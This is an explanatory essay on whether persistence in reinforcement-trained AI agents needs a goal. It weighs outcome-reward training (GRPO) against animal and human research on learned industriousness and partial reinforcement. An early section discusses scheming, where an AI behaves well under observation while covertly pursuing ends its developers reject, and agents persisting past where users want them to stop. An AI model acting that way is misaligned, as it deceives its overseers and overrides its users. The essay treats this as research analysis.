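# Learned industriousness and partial reinforcement as explanations of persistence in AI agents trained by reinforcement learning

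## Why might persistence in an AI agent need no goal to explain it?

Persistence means continuing to work on a task after failure, by the same method or a new one. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when something blocked their work, while a model trained for long tasks often kept trying. Such systems are language-model agents, in which a language model, a network trained to continue text, writes commands, reads their output and writes further commands in response.

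There are at least two ways to explain such a change. The goal explanation is that the agent wants a particular outcome and keeps trying because it has not happened yet. The reinforcement explanation, which does not require the agent to want anything, is that training rewarded attempts in which the agent carried on after a setback. This made carrying on more likely, much as giving a hungry rat food when it presses a lever makes it more likely to press the lever again.

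Two findings from psychological research on persistence in animals and people look relevant to AI agents. Reward for hard work on one task can raise effort on others, which the psychologist Robert Eisenberger explained with a theory of learned industriousness. And behaviour rewarded only some of the time often lasts longer after rewards stop than behaviour rewarded every time, which psychologists call the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. Whether either finding carries over to language models is an open question, and it depends on how closely a model's training resembles an animal's.

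### Goals and scheming

The choice of explanation matters to people who ask whether AI systems could scheme, meaning behave well under observation while covertly working toward an end that their developers would reject. A scheming system must keep its end from one situation to the next, because an agent that behaves well today so that it can act on that end next month must still be pursuing it then. Such an end is a unified goal, a single represented outcome that guides an agent's behaviour across many situations. "Represented" means that some state inside the system stands for the outcome and helps to produce the behaviour.

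The only goal that the reinforcement explanation does without is a unified one, meaning an outcome that the agent carries from one task to the next. The explanation can allow that an agent told to repair a program may well represent the repaired program while it works. A disagreement about what goals are underlies this distinction. Goal realists hold that goals are distinct internal states that drive behaviour, while goal reductionists hold that talk of goals summarises many learned patterns.

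Suppose an agent meets an obstacle and tries eleven ways around it. If only a system with a unified goal would do this, the attempts are evidence of such a goal, and anyone worried about scheming should take them seriously. But they reveal very little about scheming if ordinary training produces the same behaviour in a system without a unified goal. The agent could still be dangerous, since a strong habit of persisting can take it well past the point where its user would have wanted it to stop. A developer can respond to a habit by rewarding the model for stopping at the right moment, whereas a model with a unified goal may learn to stop only where stopping barely hinders that goal.

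Animal psychology has a more modest version of the distinction, between goal-directed and habitual control, which Cesarano (2026) describes in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a theoretical paper on teaching methods for autistic learners. A learner under goal-directed control that has just eaten its fill immediately works less for food. Under habitual control, it slows down only after it has received the food again and found it worth less than before. Both kinds of control can operate in the same learner, and habit tends to take over after long practice, so habit and goals may both help explain even a rat's behavior.

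### Reinforcement, extinction and secondary reward

The reinforcement explanation takes its vocabulary from laboratory experiments. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner described the standard arrangement in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), an article for the magazine *American Scientist*. When a hungry pigeon in a box pecks a small disk, a tray of grain comes within its reach for about four seconds, and the bird then pecks more often. The grain is a reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely. Similarly, a child who gets a laugh by pulling a face will pull it again. The definition refers only to behaviour, so it applies whether or not the pigeon enjoys the grain or has grain in mind when it pecks.

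When Skinner disconnected the tray, the rate of pecking fell to its original level or below. Psychologists call this decline extinction, and they use the same word for the procedure of stopping the reward. A commuter who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing will likewise press it less and less once it has stopped working.

A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Under continuous reinforcement every correct response earns one, and under partial reinforcement only some do. Skinner's everyday examples included piecework, in which a worker is paid each time they finish a set number of items, and gambling, in which the number of plays between wins varies more or less at random. He added that animals on schedules like those in gambling will work at a net loss, for instance by spending more energy on their responses than they get from the food.

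One of his pigeons had reached a schedule of 900 pecks for each delivery of grain. With the tray disconnected, it pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours, or between four and five times a second. The goal explanation could account for the first few thousand pecks, since the bird was used to hundreds of fruitless pecks in a row and may still have expected grain. But by the end of that time it had gone through the equivalent of about eighty missed deliveries, and the length of its training seems a better guide to its behaviour than anything it stood to gain.

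A secondary reward is something that has become rewarding by being paired with a reward. For example, a stamp on a café's loyalty card is worthless on its own, but customers like to get one because a full card brings a free coffee. Cesarano's examples are praise and classroom tokens, which can bridge a long delay between an act and the main reward because they arrive immediately. In Eisenberger's theory, effort itself plays a similar role.

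### How outcome reward trains a language model

In machine learning, reinforcement is a number that a training program uses to change a model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step its weights determine the probability it assigns to every token that could come next.

An outcome reward is given only for the final result of an attempt, not for the steps along the way. An episode is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final reward, and may contain many failed tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common outcome-reward method with four steps.

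1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. It picks each token partly at random, in line with the probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A checking program scores each finished attempt: 1 for success, 0 for failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

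In symbols, if attempt *i* in a group of *N* receives the reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Some versions of the method also divide the advantage by the spread of the group's scores, and many limit how far a single update can usefully move a token's probability.

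Training assigns one advantage to the whole attempt. *VERPO* (2026) describes a related training method that also gives every token of a response the same advantage. This doesn't distinguish the steps that led to the success from the others. If an agent ran five commands that failed and a sixth that worked, training strengthens all six, along with whatever the model wrote between them before trying again.

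A small calculation shows how this could produce persistence. Suppose an agent runs into an error message early in each of eight attempts. In four of them it gives up and scores 0. In the other four it carries on, and it succeeds in two of those. The average score is again 0.25.

| What the attempt did after the error | Attempts | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried on and succeeded | 2 | +0.75 | +1.5 |
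| Carried on and failed | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Gave up | 4 | −0.25 | −1.0 |

Carrying on scores a total of +1.0 and giving up scores −1.0. In general, if the agent succeeds in *k* of *N* attempts and gives up in *s* of them, the total for carrying on is *ks*/*N*, which is above zero whenever the agent succeeds at least once and gives up at least once. So this scoring favours carrying on even if it rarely works, because giving up never earns a reward.

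This simplified case treats each attempt as a single choice, doesn't penalize extra steps and never rewards a justified decision to stop. Different scoring would change the result. A calculation of this kind can show that outcome reward could make a model persistent without giving it a unified goal, but it cannot show that a persistent model lacks one. A model with the goal of succeeding would also carry on after the error and earn the same rewards.

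Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. One reason, according to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), is that a released model's test results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights puts those approvals in doubt. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys newer methods that do update a model while it works. Usually, though, when an agent's command fails for the twentieth time, its weights are the same as they were before the first failure, so the agent is not going through extinction as Skinner's pigeon did. The failures are in the text that the model reads and may well affect what it writes next, but any readiness to continue or give up was already there when the task began.

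### Persistence and perseveration

An agent's persistence may be sensible or pointless. Perseveration means repeating a failed action when the evidence favours trying something else. A puzzle that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built for their experiments makes the difference precise. A player has a key and a hammer to open a locked chest. With most chests, the key works four times out of five and the hammer does nothing. The other 5% have changed so that the key never works and the hammer does, but a failed turn of the key looks the same as it does with an ordinary chest.

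After *k* failures, the probability that the chest is one of the changed ones is

*π*(*k*) = *ν* / (*ν* + (1 − *ν*) × 0.2ᵏ),

where *ν* is the share of changed chests, here 0.05, and 0.2 is the chance that the key fails on a normal chest. The probability rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has one move left, the hammer becomes the better bet once the probability passes about 44%. The best player therefore turns the key, turns it again after the first failure, and picks up the hammer after the second.

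Both the second turn of the key and the switch to the hammer are persistence, since the player is still working on the chest. A third turn of the key would be perseveration. When repeating an action becomes perseveration depends on the evidence. If 30% of chests had changed, the same formula would give a 68% chance that this chest had changed after a single failure, and even the second turn of the key would be a mistake. An observer who sees only that an agent repeated an action cannot tell whether it was persistence or perseveration.

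The research literature does not consistently distinguish persistence from perseveration. In clinical use, perseveration is a symptom. Lamar and Libon (2018), in *Perseveration*, define it as the repeated use of a response that no longer suits the situation. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, in a passage that the Fondation Alzheimer reproduces, begins its definition of perseveration with the word "persistence" and describes it as "continuance of the same behavior despite repeated failures or clear reasons for stopping". Research on conditioning mixes the terms too. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (2017), which models the effects of partial reinforcement, uses "perseverate" for subjects that keep responding after the reward has become rarer or stopped, whether or not they have had enough evidence to recognize the change.

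A goal does not easily explain perseveration, in which an agent keeps repeating a failed method. An agent that wanted a chest open, and could weigh the evidence, would stop trying a key that kept failing. But an agent can want something and still reason badly about how to get it, as people often do. Flexible persistence, in which the agent drops a failed method and finds another, may not need a goal either, even though the methods change while the outcome they serve stays the same. Outcome reward strengthens every token of a successful attempt, including those in which the model switched methods, so training could make switching methods as strong a habit as repeating the same one.

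## Does reward for effort on one task raise effort on another?

In many experiments, rats that had to work hard for food on one task later worked harder on a different one. People show a similar effect, although it was small in the largest recent experiments. *Learned Industriousness* (Eisenberger, 1992) explained the earlier findings with a single theory.

### How effort could become rewarding

Eisenberger started from the law of least effort, which the American psychologist Clark Hull stated in 1943. If two actions have earned an animal the same reward equally often, it gradually learns to choose the one that takes less work. Rats that press a lever for food, for example, gradually come to press with close to the minimum force needed, and they generally take the shorter of two runways. Eisenberger agreed that this shows that effort is unpleasant, but he pointed out that animals outside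 the laboratory seldom have both an easy and a hard way to get the same reward. More often, harder work brings a bigger reward, and the animal has to decide whether the extra reward is worth the extra effort.

His theory is about how experience changes that decision. A rat that has to press a stiff lever for food feels a sensation of effort, which it dislikes. Because food repeatedly follows that sensation, the sensation gains secondary reward value and becomes less unpleasant. When the rat later meets a different hard task, it feels a similar sensation, minds it less than it once would have, and works harder.

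The last step depends on effort feeling much the same across tasks. Eisenberger assumed that pressing harder, longer, more often or more precisely all produce similar sensations, and that mental effort is enough like physical effort for some learning to transfer between them. He did not think the sensations were fully interchangeable.

To make the theory more exact, suppose a rat values each food pellet at 1 and loses *c* for each unit of effort. A stiff lever requires three units of effort and gives two pellets, while a light lever requires one unit and gives one pellet. The stiff lever is then worth 2 − 3*c* and the light lever 1 − *c*, so the rat prefers the stiff lever only if *c* is below 0.5. Training that lowers *c* from 0.6 to 0.4 would change its choice. If both levers gave one pellet, it would pick the light one at either value of *c*. Eisenberger also concluded that an industrious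 animal still takes the easier way to a given reward but will do more extra work for a larger one.

On this account, rewarding effort on one task makes effort on the next less aversive. The rat need not keep a particular outcome in mind between the runway and the lever, so the theory could explain why persistence spreads across tasks without assuming a unified goal.

Eisenberger drew several further predictions from the theory. Reward for easy work should make low effort more attractive and high effort less so. Training on a variety of hard tasks should make effort transfer more widely, because it ties the value of effort to more kinds of situation. If one person or place always goes with reward for hard work, and another with reward for easy work, the extra effort should appear mainly around the first person or in the first place.

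### Experiments with rats

The earliest of these experiments varied how many responses a reward required. In a 1967 study that Eisenberger describes, Wenrich and colleagues gave one group of rats food after every trip down a runway and another group food after every 15th trip. All the rats then learned to press a lever, with food after every press. When the researchers stopped the food, the rats that had run 15 trips per reward pressed more than the others. In 1976, McCuller, Wong and Amsel found that the effect also transferred from lever to runway. Rats that had pressed a lever 15 times for each reward later ran faster in a runway that no longer led to food. The difference remained even after the rats had relearned to run for food and gone through extinction a second time.

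Effort may not have been responsible. A rat that gets food on every 15th trip does more work per meal, but it also gets used to making fourteen trips in a row without food. It may have learned to keep going after failure while disliking effort as much as before.

In 1979 Eisenberger and three colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities by varying how hard rats had to press a lever. They first trained the rats to run back and forth in a runway for food, to measure each animal's usual rate. Some of the rats then had to press the lever firmly for food, while others could press it lightly. This design also has a problem, because rats on the stiff lever make many presses that are too weak to count, so they also make more responses per pellet and fail more often.

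The researchers dealt with this by yoking, which means pairing animals from different groups so that they share some part of their experience. Whenever a rat pressed the stiff lever too weakly, the researchers added one press to the number its partner had to make on the light lever. The two rats in each pair therefore made the same number of presses per pellet but used different amounts of force. When the rats returned to the runway and no longer received food there, those trained on the stiff lever ran at a substantially higher rate than those trained on the light lever. In related experiments, the rats still received food in the runway at unpredictable intervals, and those trained on the stiff lever again ran faster than rats trained on the light lever and rats with no lever training.

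A later experiment, from 1989, offered rats almost the same choice as in the calculation above. One compartment gave two pellets for a hard press and the other gave one pellet for a light press. After the researchers had measured each rat's preference, one group had to make five round trips in a runway for every pellet. These rats then chose the hard press more often than before, and continued to do so through 12 test sessions. A second group, which got a pellet for every round trip, did not change its preference. Neither did two yoked groups, which spent the same time in the runway as the working rats and received free food on the same schedule, so time in the runway and the feeding schedule alone do not explain the change.

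This experiment is good evidence that working made the rats more willing to work. It gives less support to the prediction about easy work. Rats that earned a pellet with every trip were predicted to come to dislike the hard press more, but their preference did not change.

### Experiments with people

Eisenberger and Leonard (1980) varied the mental difficulty of a task given to students. One group got complex anagrams, which are scrambled letters to rearrange into a word. Each student in this group had a yoked partner, who got a simple anagram whenever the first student solved a complex one and an unsolvable anagram whenever the first student failed. The two students therefore succeeded and failed equally often and in the same order, but only the first had to think hard to succeed. A control group just read the solution words. All the students then worked on perceptual problems that nobody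 could solve, and those who had solved complex anagrams persisted longest.

Eisenberger (1979), in *Transfer of persistence across behaviors*, tested the idea in a psychiatric ward and a school. On the ward, a staff psychologist first asked depressed patients to sort punched cards for as long as they liked, and came by every 15 minutes to thank them for each new set. A ward attendant then asked two groups of patients for help with cleaning and maintenance on eight to ten occasions, thanking one group after every task and the other after every four or five. A third group had only the ward's normal routine. When the psychologist asked for help with the cards again, the patients who had been thanked after every four or five tasks sorted for longer and completed more sets than before. Their lead over the other groups shrank over the four test sessions but did not disappear.

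At school, children with learning disabilities earned tokens for reading and spelling words correctly. Some needed one correct word per token, and others needed four or five. Later, during a 50-minute mathematics test, a teacher's aide who did not know the children's groups watched each child for ten seconds of every minute. The children who had done more work per token were working in far more of these observations and solved many more problems. They also did better on a handwriting assignment.

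These two experiments found large differences in natural settings, but their samples were tiny. The first had 12 patients in three groups, about four in each, and the second had 11 children. In groups that small, one unusually diligent patient can change the average a lot. The experiments are better evidence that the effect can occur outside a laboratory than of how big it is.

Experiments with students supported Eisenberger's other predictions. In one, college women trained on anagrams, mathematics problems, perceptual problems or a mixture of all three, then wrote a short essay. Those who had trained on the mixture wrote the longest essays and the best for their length. All the groups had trained on the same total number of problems, so the difference came from variety.

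Another experiment tested whether a cue could limit the effect to one experimenter. Two experimenters took turns giving students pairs of cartoon drawings. One always asked them to find five differences, and the other asked for one. Then one of the two assigned a short essay. Students wrote longer and better essays for the experimenter who had asked for five differences. The extra effort depended on who was asking, as Eisenberger had predicted, though the students could also have concluded that this experimenter had higher standards.

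What people tell themselves about a task also affects how far the learning spreads. In 1990 Eisenberger paid children for remembering pictures and taught them what to say after a success. Some learned to say that when they tried hard they did well at remembering pictures, and others that they did well in all their school work. The second group was later more willing to take on a long copying task for a large reward. This suggests that some of the transfer in people depends on how they describe their own efforts, which has no equivalent in rats.

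### Rival explanations

A fast pace could also carry over from one task to another. A rat that must run 15 trips for a meal eats sooner if it hurries, and it may then keep hurrying when it presses a lever. This could explain some of the experiments that varied the number of responses, but not those that varied force. Rats on the stiff lever needed no more presses or time to earn their food than rats on the light one, so they had no greater reason to learn to hurry. The choice experiment is even harder to explain by pace, because learning to run quickly in a runway gives a rat no reason to prefer two pellets for a hard press over one pellet for a light press.

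The psychologist Howard Rachlin suggested to Eisenberger that animals might learn a rule that persistence is rewarded. Eisenberger accepted that this could be part of the explanation, but he did not think it could be all of it. The rats in the choice experiment already knew exactly what each compartment required and what reward it gave, so they had no rule left to learn about the compartments, but their preference still changed.

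In people, success at hard problems may also build confidence. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people's beliefs about their own abilities determine how long they persist. Yoking does not rule out this explanation in the anagram experiment. Each student and their yoked partner had the same number of successes, but solving a hard anagram may well raise a student's confidence more than solving an easy one. The yoked partners also failed whenever a problem was hard, so they could have learned that effort was useless. The gap between the groups might reflect the yoked partners' discouragement as much as the other students' industriousness.

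An experiment with second- and third-grade children gave Eisenberger a better answer to Bandura. The children could copy nonsense words for a large sum of money or do nothing for a small sum. Over the following days, some earned money for hard versions of counting, memory and shape-matching tasks, and others for easy versions. When offered the choice again, the children rewarded for hard tasks chose to copy more often than before. Here too, reward for easy tasks did not change preferences. Copying nonsense is tedious, but all the children had already shown they could do it, so their confidence in their ability was probably not what changed.

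People may also work hard because they guess that the experimenter wants them to. This cannot explain the results with rats, and some of the human experiments made it less likely by changing the people or the setting. On the ward, the attendant gave the training and the psychologist ran the test. In 1981, Boyagian and Nation rewarded students for pressing a pad either hard or lightly, then told them they would take part in a second experiment, with a new experimenter in another place. The students who had pressed hard solved anagrams faster. But in the experiment with two experimenters, guesses about what each of them wanted could explain the whole result.

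Eisenberger also compared effort with waiting. Long waits for food made rats more willing to wait for a larger reward later, but not to press hard for one. Hard work for food made them more willing to work for a larger reward, but not to wait for one. Experiments with children gave similar results. If the training had taught rats and children to put up with frustration, each kind of practice should have helped with the other. This is a problem for theories that explain all persistence by frustration, though a good deal of other evidence supports those theories.

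### The effort paradox

Most researchers still treat effort as a cost. Kukkonen (2025) calls the unpleasantness of mental effort a robust finding, citing a 2024 meta-analysis. Yet people climb mountains and do crosswords for pleasure. In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue that effort is both costly and valued, and that the leading models in psychology and economics have neglected its value.

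Much of their evidence concerns the products of effort. People will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same piece assembled by an expert. This differs from enjoying the assembly, since someone may be proud of a bookcase and hope never to build another. Learned industriousness is one of the few theories in their review under which effort itself gains value, or at least becomes less unpleasant.

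Researchers covered by Neuroscience News go further and argue that people avoid wasted effort, not effort as such. They point out that people prefer the easiest path only when the rewards are equal, and that this preference disappears once the benefits justify the work. But we would expect the same pattern if people did avoid effort as such and weighed it against the reward. The rat in the calculation above also takes the harder option when the extra pellet is worth the effort. A stronger test is whether anyone chooses harder work when it brings no extra reward.

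### Newer experiments

Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022) ran that test in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*. In the lab, 121 people did a memory task in which they saw letters one at a time and pressed a key when a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. They received up to 60 cents after each block of letters. For one group, harder blocks paid more, and within each level of difficulty the pay depended on how hard the person was working. The researchers estimated effort from the time between the electrical signal for the heart to contract and the moment blood leaves it, which gets shorter as people work harder. In the control group, payments were random.

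About 15 minutes later, people worked on 50 addition problems, for which they could choose among five levels of difficulty. They knew that they would get no further pay and no feedback. The group whose pay had followed effort chose an average level of 3.10, against 2.87 in the control group, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for how good people thought they were at mathematics (*p* = 0.029) and just short of significant without that adjustment (*p* = 0.055).

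They then ran five versions online with a total of 1,457 people. The table gives each difference in standard deviations (*d*). Positive numbers mean that the group rewarded for effort chose harder problems.

| Online experiment | People | Difference (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 228 | 0.23 | 0.083 |
| 2b | 255 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 2c | 241 | 0.29 | 0.026 |
| 2d | 233 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2e | 500 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
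| All five | 1,457 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

Only two of the five experiments found a statistically significant difference on their own, but all five differences were in the predicted direction, and the largest experiment gave one of the clearest results. Their combined estimate is a small effect of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.33. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one rewarded for effort would have chosen harder problems than the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

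The control groups also chose harder problems than they had to, for no pay, and in the laboratory their average choice was close to the middle of the difficulty scale. Something other than the training, perhaps boredom with very easy sums, was already drawing people to harder problems, and the training slightly increased that tendency. The result therefore doesn't show that reward made people enjoy effort they had previously disliked.

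The other reason is that the online experiments could not measure participants' heart activity, so pay depended only on the difficulty of the block. People may have learned to associate money with hard tasks without coming to feel any differently about effort. Clay and colleagues say they cannot rule out this possibility, including a short-lived, habit-like bias toward difficult options, but they think it is unlikely after such a brief training phase. If it were true, there would still be transfer from one task to another, but Eisenberger's explanation of it would be wrong.

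Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasure of effort*, tested whether people enjoy effort more after being rewarded for it. They trained 194 people on a similar memory task. One group's pay followed their effort, while each person in the control group received the same amounts as someone in the first group, but in a random order. Everyone then did easy and hard sums without pay while electrodes recorded the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile. After hard sums, this muscle was more active in the group whose pay had followed their effort. The groups did not differ before or during the sums.

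However, the two groups did not differ in how much they said they wanted to do the sums or had liked them. The researchers emphasize that, among people rewarded for effort, smiling was linked to liking on the hard sums. People who smiled more overall gave higher ratings, but changes in smiling from one sum to the next were not reliably linked to changes in the same person's ratings. This analysis was also exploratory, so the main evidence that people learned to enjoy effort is the activity of one facial muscle at one moment in the task.

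The review *Training Willpower* describes another possibility, that the feeling of effort is a signal that makes a person expect a larger reward at the end. Such a signal could keep people going even if they did not enjoy the work, and Clay and colleagues also leave this possibility open. But a conscious expectation of money seems unlikely to explain their results, because they had told people that no more money was coming.

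Kraus and colleagues also cite a separate study that compared reward for effort with reward for performance, and describe its results as similar but weaker. The comparison matters because most rewards outside the laboratory depend on success. People fail at hard tasks more often than at easy ones, so someone rewarded only for success may learn that effort predicts failure. Clay and colleagues suggest that this is why so many people avoid effort. Outcome reward in AI training also depends only on success.

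Tests with physical exercise have given mixed results. Bustamante, Davis and Marquez (2014), in *A Test of Learned Industriousness in the Physical Activity Domain*, compared people after hard and easy exercise and found no sign that hard exercise made them work harder at a mental task. The hard-exercise group persisted less, by about half a standard deviation, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers thought that the exercise and the mental task might have been too different, or that the after-effects of intense exercise might have hidden any benefit.

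Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues (2026), in *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, tested a much longer programme. Of 62 young adults, 34 did intense jumping exercises three times a week for eight weeks, and the rest kept to their normal routines. Both groups rode an exercise bike before and after. The training did not change how much people liked exerting themselves on the bike or how hard they chose to ride. Because the researchers gave no reward for effort and general fitness did not improve, people may have associated the jumping with little except tiredness. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Eisenberger's theory, which requires reward.

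Other exercise studies did find a change. *Regular Exercise Enhances Task-Based Industriousness in Laboratory Rats* reports a benefit in animals. In people, Stähler and colleagues describe a study by Bernacer and colleagues in which inactive volunteers did three months of gentle exercise, after which the effort required had less influence on their choices. These volunteers received no explicit reward either, though Stähler's team suggests that gains such as better fitness may have served as one. Bernacer and colleagues did not test whether the change extended to other kinds of task.

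### How far and how long the effect carries

The tasks in these experiments often looked different, but the setting stayed much the same. Running down a runway and pressing a lever use different movements, but both were ways for a laboratory rat to get food. The schoolchildren went from spelling to mathematics in the same classroom and earned the same sort of tokens. Clay's volunteers went from remembering letters to adding numbers in one sitting. Physical and mental work differ more, and the evidence for transfer from one to the other is mixed. Boyagian and Nation found it with a pressure pad, but Bustamante did not find it with exercise.

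Eisenberger also found that transfer was strongest when the two tasks called for the same kind of effort. Children who earned points for reading accurately later produced more accurate drawings and stories, while those who earned points for reading quickly later wrote their stories faster. So "effort" may be too broad a name for what the children learned, some of which seems to have been a habit of working carefully or quickly.

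One experiment trained rats in their home cages and tested them in a runway in another room. Some rats had to gnaw their food through the mesh of a wire hopper, while others ate from the cage floor. After 27 days, the rats that had gnawed for their food ran more than the others once running was no longer rewarded, but nine days of gnawing made no such difference. Perhaps the most surprising transfer was to honesty. Most students who had worked through difficult problems still cheated on a later set of anagrams, but they falsely claimed fewer solutions than students who had done easy problems or none.

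The rats' new preferences lasted through 12 sessions and the patients' extra work through four, with some decline. The human laboratory experiments usually tested people straight after training. In Clay's experiments, the difference between the groups lasted to the end of the addition task, which took about 20 minutes, but no one checked the next day. Eisenberger believed that years of rewarded effort in childhood produce industrious adults. He based this partly on questionnaires and case studies of exceptionally hard workers, almost all of whom had grown up with strong rewards for hard work on a variety of tasks. That fits his theory, but industrious parents may both reward effort and pass on a disposition to it, and experiments with a quarter of an hour of training cannot separate the effect of the rewards from that of the disposition.

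## Why does occasional reward often outlast constant reward?

In the standard experiment, researchers train two groups of rats to run down a runway to a box. One group finds food in the box on every trip, and the other finds it on a random half of its trips. The researchers then stop supplying food and measure how long, or how fast, the rats keep running. The rats that found food on half their trips usually keep running longer, even though each trip took them no more effort.

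The American psychologist Lloyd Humphreys reported the effect in people in 1939. His volunteers saw a light and then felt a puff of air on the eye, and they began to blink when the light came on. A puff followed every light for one group and only half the lights for another. After the puffs stopped, the second group kept blinking longer. This was classical conditioning, in which one event comes to signal another regardless of what the learner does. Hilton (1967) noted in a doctoral thesis that researchers had great difficulty finding the effect in animals with this method, but found it easily when animals had to act to get their reward. The main theories therefore grew out of experiments with rats running for food.

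### A puzzle for theories of habit strength

Psychologists at the time generally assumed that each reward strengthens a habit and that stronger habits last longer. Clark Hull, whose law of least effort was Eisenberger's starting point, built a theory on this idea in a 1943 book. By this theory, a rat that finds food on 50 of 100 trips has a weaker habit than one that finds it on all 100, and should give up sooner. According to Capaldi's *The sequential view* (1994), Hull barely mentioned partial reinforcement in the book, except to admit that it might cause problems for his theory.

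In experiments, a rat that has found food on half of its trips usually keeps running longer after the food stops than a rat that has always found it, but a simple model of habit strength predicts the opposite. Suppose that the strength of a habit lies between 0 and 1. Each trip with food moves it a tenth of the way toward 1, and each trip without food moves it a tenth of the way toward 0. After long training, the strength is close to 1 for the rat that always finds food and about 0.5 for the rat that finds it half of the time. If a rat stops running when the strength drops below 0.1, the first rat stops after 22 trips without food and the second after 16. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, one of the most influential models of learning, follows the same principle, and Capaldi criticizes it for making the same wrong prediction.

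Two other findings suggest that a rat's persistence depends on the conditions under which it learned to run, as well as on how strongly it learned. *Resistance to Extinction*, a university textbook chapter, reports that rats rewarded on every trip tend to give up sooner if the rewards were large or the training was long, even though both should have made the habit stronger.

### The discrimination account

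The psychologists O. H. Mowrer and Helen Jones suggested that an animal keeps responding until it can tell that the situation has changed. For a rat that has always found food, a single empty box is a clear change. A rat that has found food half the time is used to empty boxes, so it needs a longer run of them before it has much reason to think anything has changed.

If food still comes half the time, the chance of *k* empty boxes in a row is 0.5ᵏ. Three in a row will happen one time in eight, but seven in a row less than 1% of the time. If food came on only one trip in ten, a run of empty boxes would have to reach 44 to be that unlikely. So it is reasonable for the rat to keep trying, as it is to turn the key a second time in the locked-chest puzzle.

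A more recent version counts missed rewards instead of responses. As *Affective–associative two-process theory* explains, an animal that has learned to expect only occasional rewards must respond more times to find out that they have stopped. Ten trips without food are ten missed rewards for a rat used to constant reward, but only about five for a rat used to finding food half the time. If both rats give up after the same number of missed rewards, the second will make twice as many trips.

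Experiments support the idea that noticing a change affects persistence. Welker and McAuley trained rats to press a lever in a box with wood shavings on the floor, a light above the lever and a constant noise. When the food stopped, rats whose surroundings changed at the same time gave up sooner than rats that lost only the food. Dyal and Sytsma gave two groups of rats one session of constant reward and one of partial reward, in opposite orders. The group that had partial reward last persisted longer after the food stopped. Both groups had received the same amount of partial reward, so the amount alone cannot explain the difference.

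But persistence can also survive a period of constant reward. Amsel (1994), in *Precis of Frustration Theory*, describes an experiment in which rats had partial reward, then a long break, then a block of trips that all ended in food. They were still unusually persistent when the food stopped. The first empty box should have been easy to notice after so many full ones, unless the rats also remembered the earlier partial reward. Skinner's pigeon is another difficulty, since it kept pecking through about eighty missed deliveries of grain, which was surely enough evidence for it to notice that something was different.

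### Amsel's frustration theory

Abram Amsel attributed the effect to how animals react when they don't get a reward they expected. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026), a review of a century of research, describes an early example from 1928. Monkeys that normally accepted lettuce refused to eat it when they had expected banana, and some behaved aggressively toward the experimenter. On this view, getting nothing frustrates an animal only if it expected something.

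Experiments with rats suggest that this frustration is both energizing and unpleasant. In 1952, Amsel and Roussel built a runway with two food boxes, one halfway along and one at the end. The second box always held food, but the first held food only half the time. The rats ran faster toward the second box after finding the first empty. In a later experiment by Helen Daly, rats learned to jump a hurdle just to get away from a place where food no longer came.

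Amsel's theory explains the effect of partial reward in four stages.

1. The rat finds food often enough to expect it.
2. When the box is empty, the rat feels frustrated. After this has happened several times, being in the runway makes it feel some frustration in advance.
3. This anticipated frustration makes the rat inclined to avoid the box. It still expects food as well, so it hesitates and runs less steadily.
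4. The rat keeps running, and on some trips it finds food. Because reward has followed running in a state of frustration, frustration itself begins to prompt the rat to run.

When the food stops for good, both groups of rats become frustrated. The partially rewarded rats have learned to run when frustrated, so they keep running. The constantly rewarded rats have not learned this, so their frustration drives them away from the box.

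According to the theory, losing a large reward is more frustrating than losing a small one, so large rewards should make rats give up sooner after constant reward. But they should make rats persist longer after partial reward, because those rats have learned to run despite strong frustration and received a large reward for doing so. Experiments have found both results, and *Resistance to Extinction* counts them among the theory's strongest successes. A theory based only on habit strength can't explain these opposite effects.

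Amsel also reports that alcohol and the sedative sodium amytal weaken the effect of partial reward. We would expect this if the effect depends on an unpleasant emotion that the drugs dull. However, both drugs can also impair memory, which is central to the rival theory.

### Capaldi's sequential theory

E. J. Capaldi's theory grew out of an experiment that Tyler, Wortz and Bitterman published in 1953. Rats ran down a runway that had food at the end on every second trip, with about 30 seconds between trips. Nothing in the runway showed whether food was there, but the rats gradually learned to run faster on the trips that ended in food. They must have been using the outcome of the previous trip as a cue.

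Hull and Virginia Sheffield had earlier proposed that the cue was a short-lived after-effect, such as bits of food left in the mouth. But Capaldi and Spivey found that rats could learn the same alternating pattern with 24 hours between trips. Capaldi concluded that the rats remembered whether they had found food.

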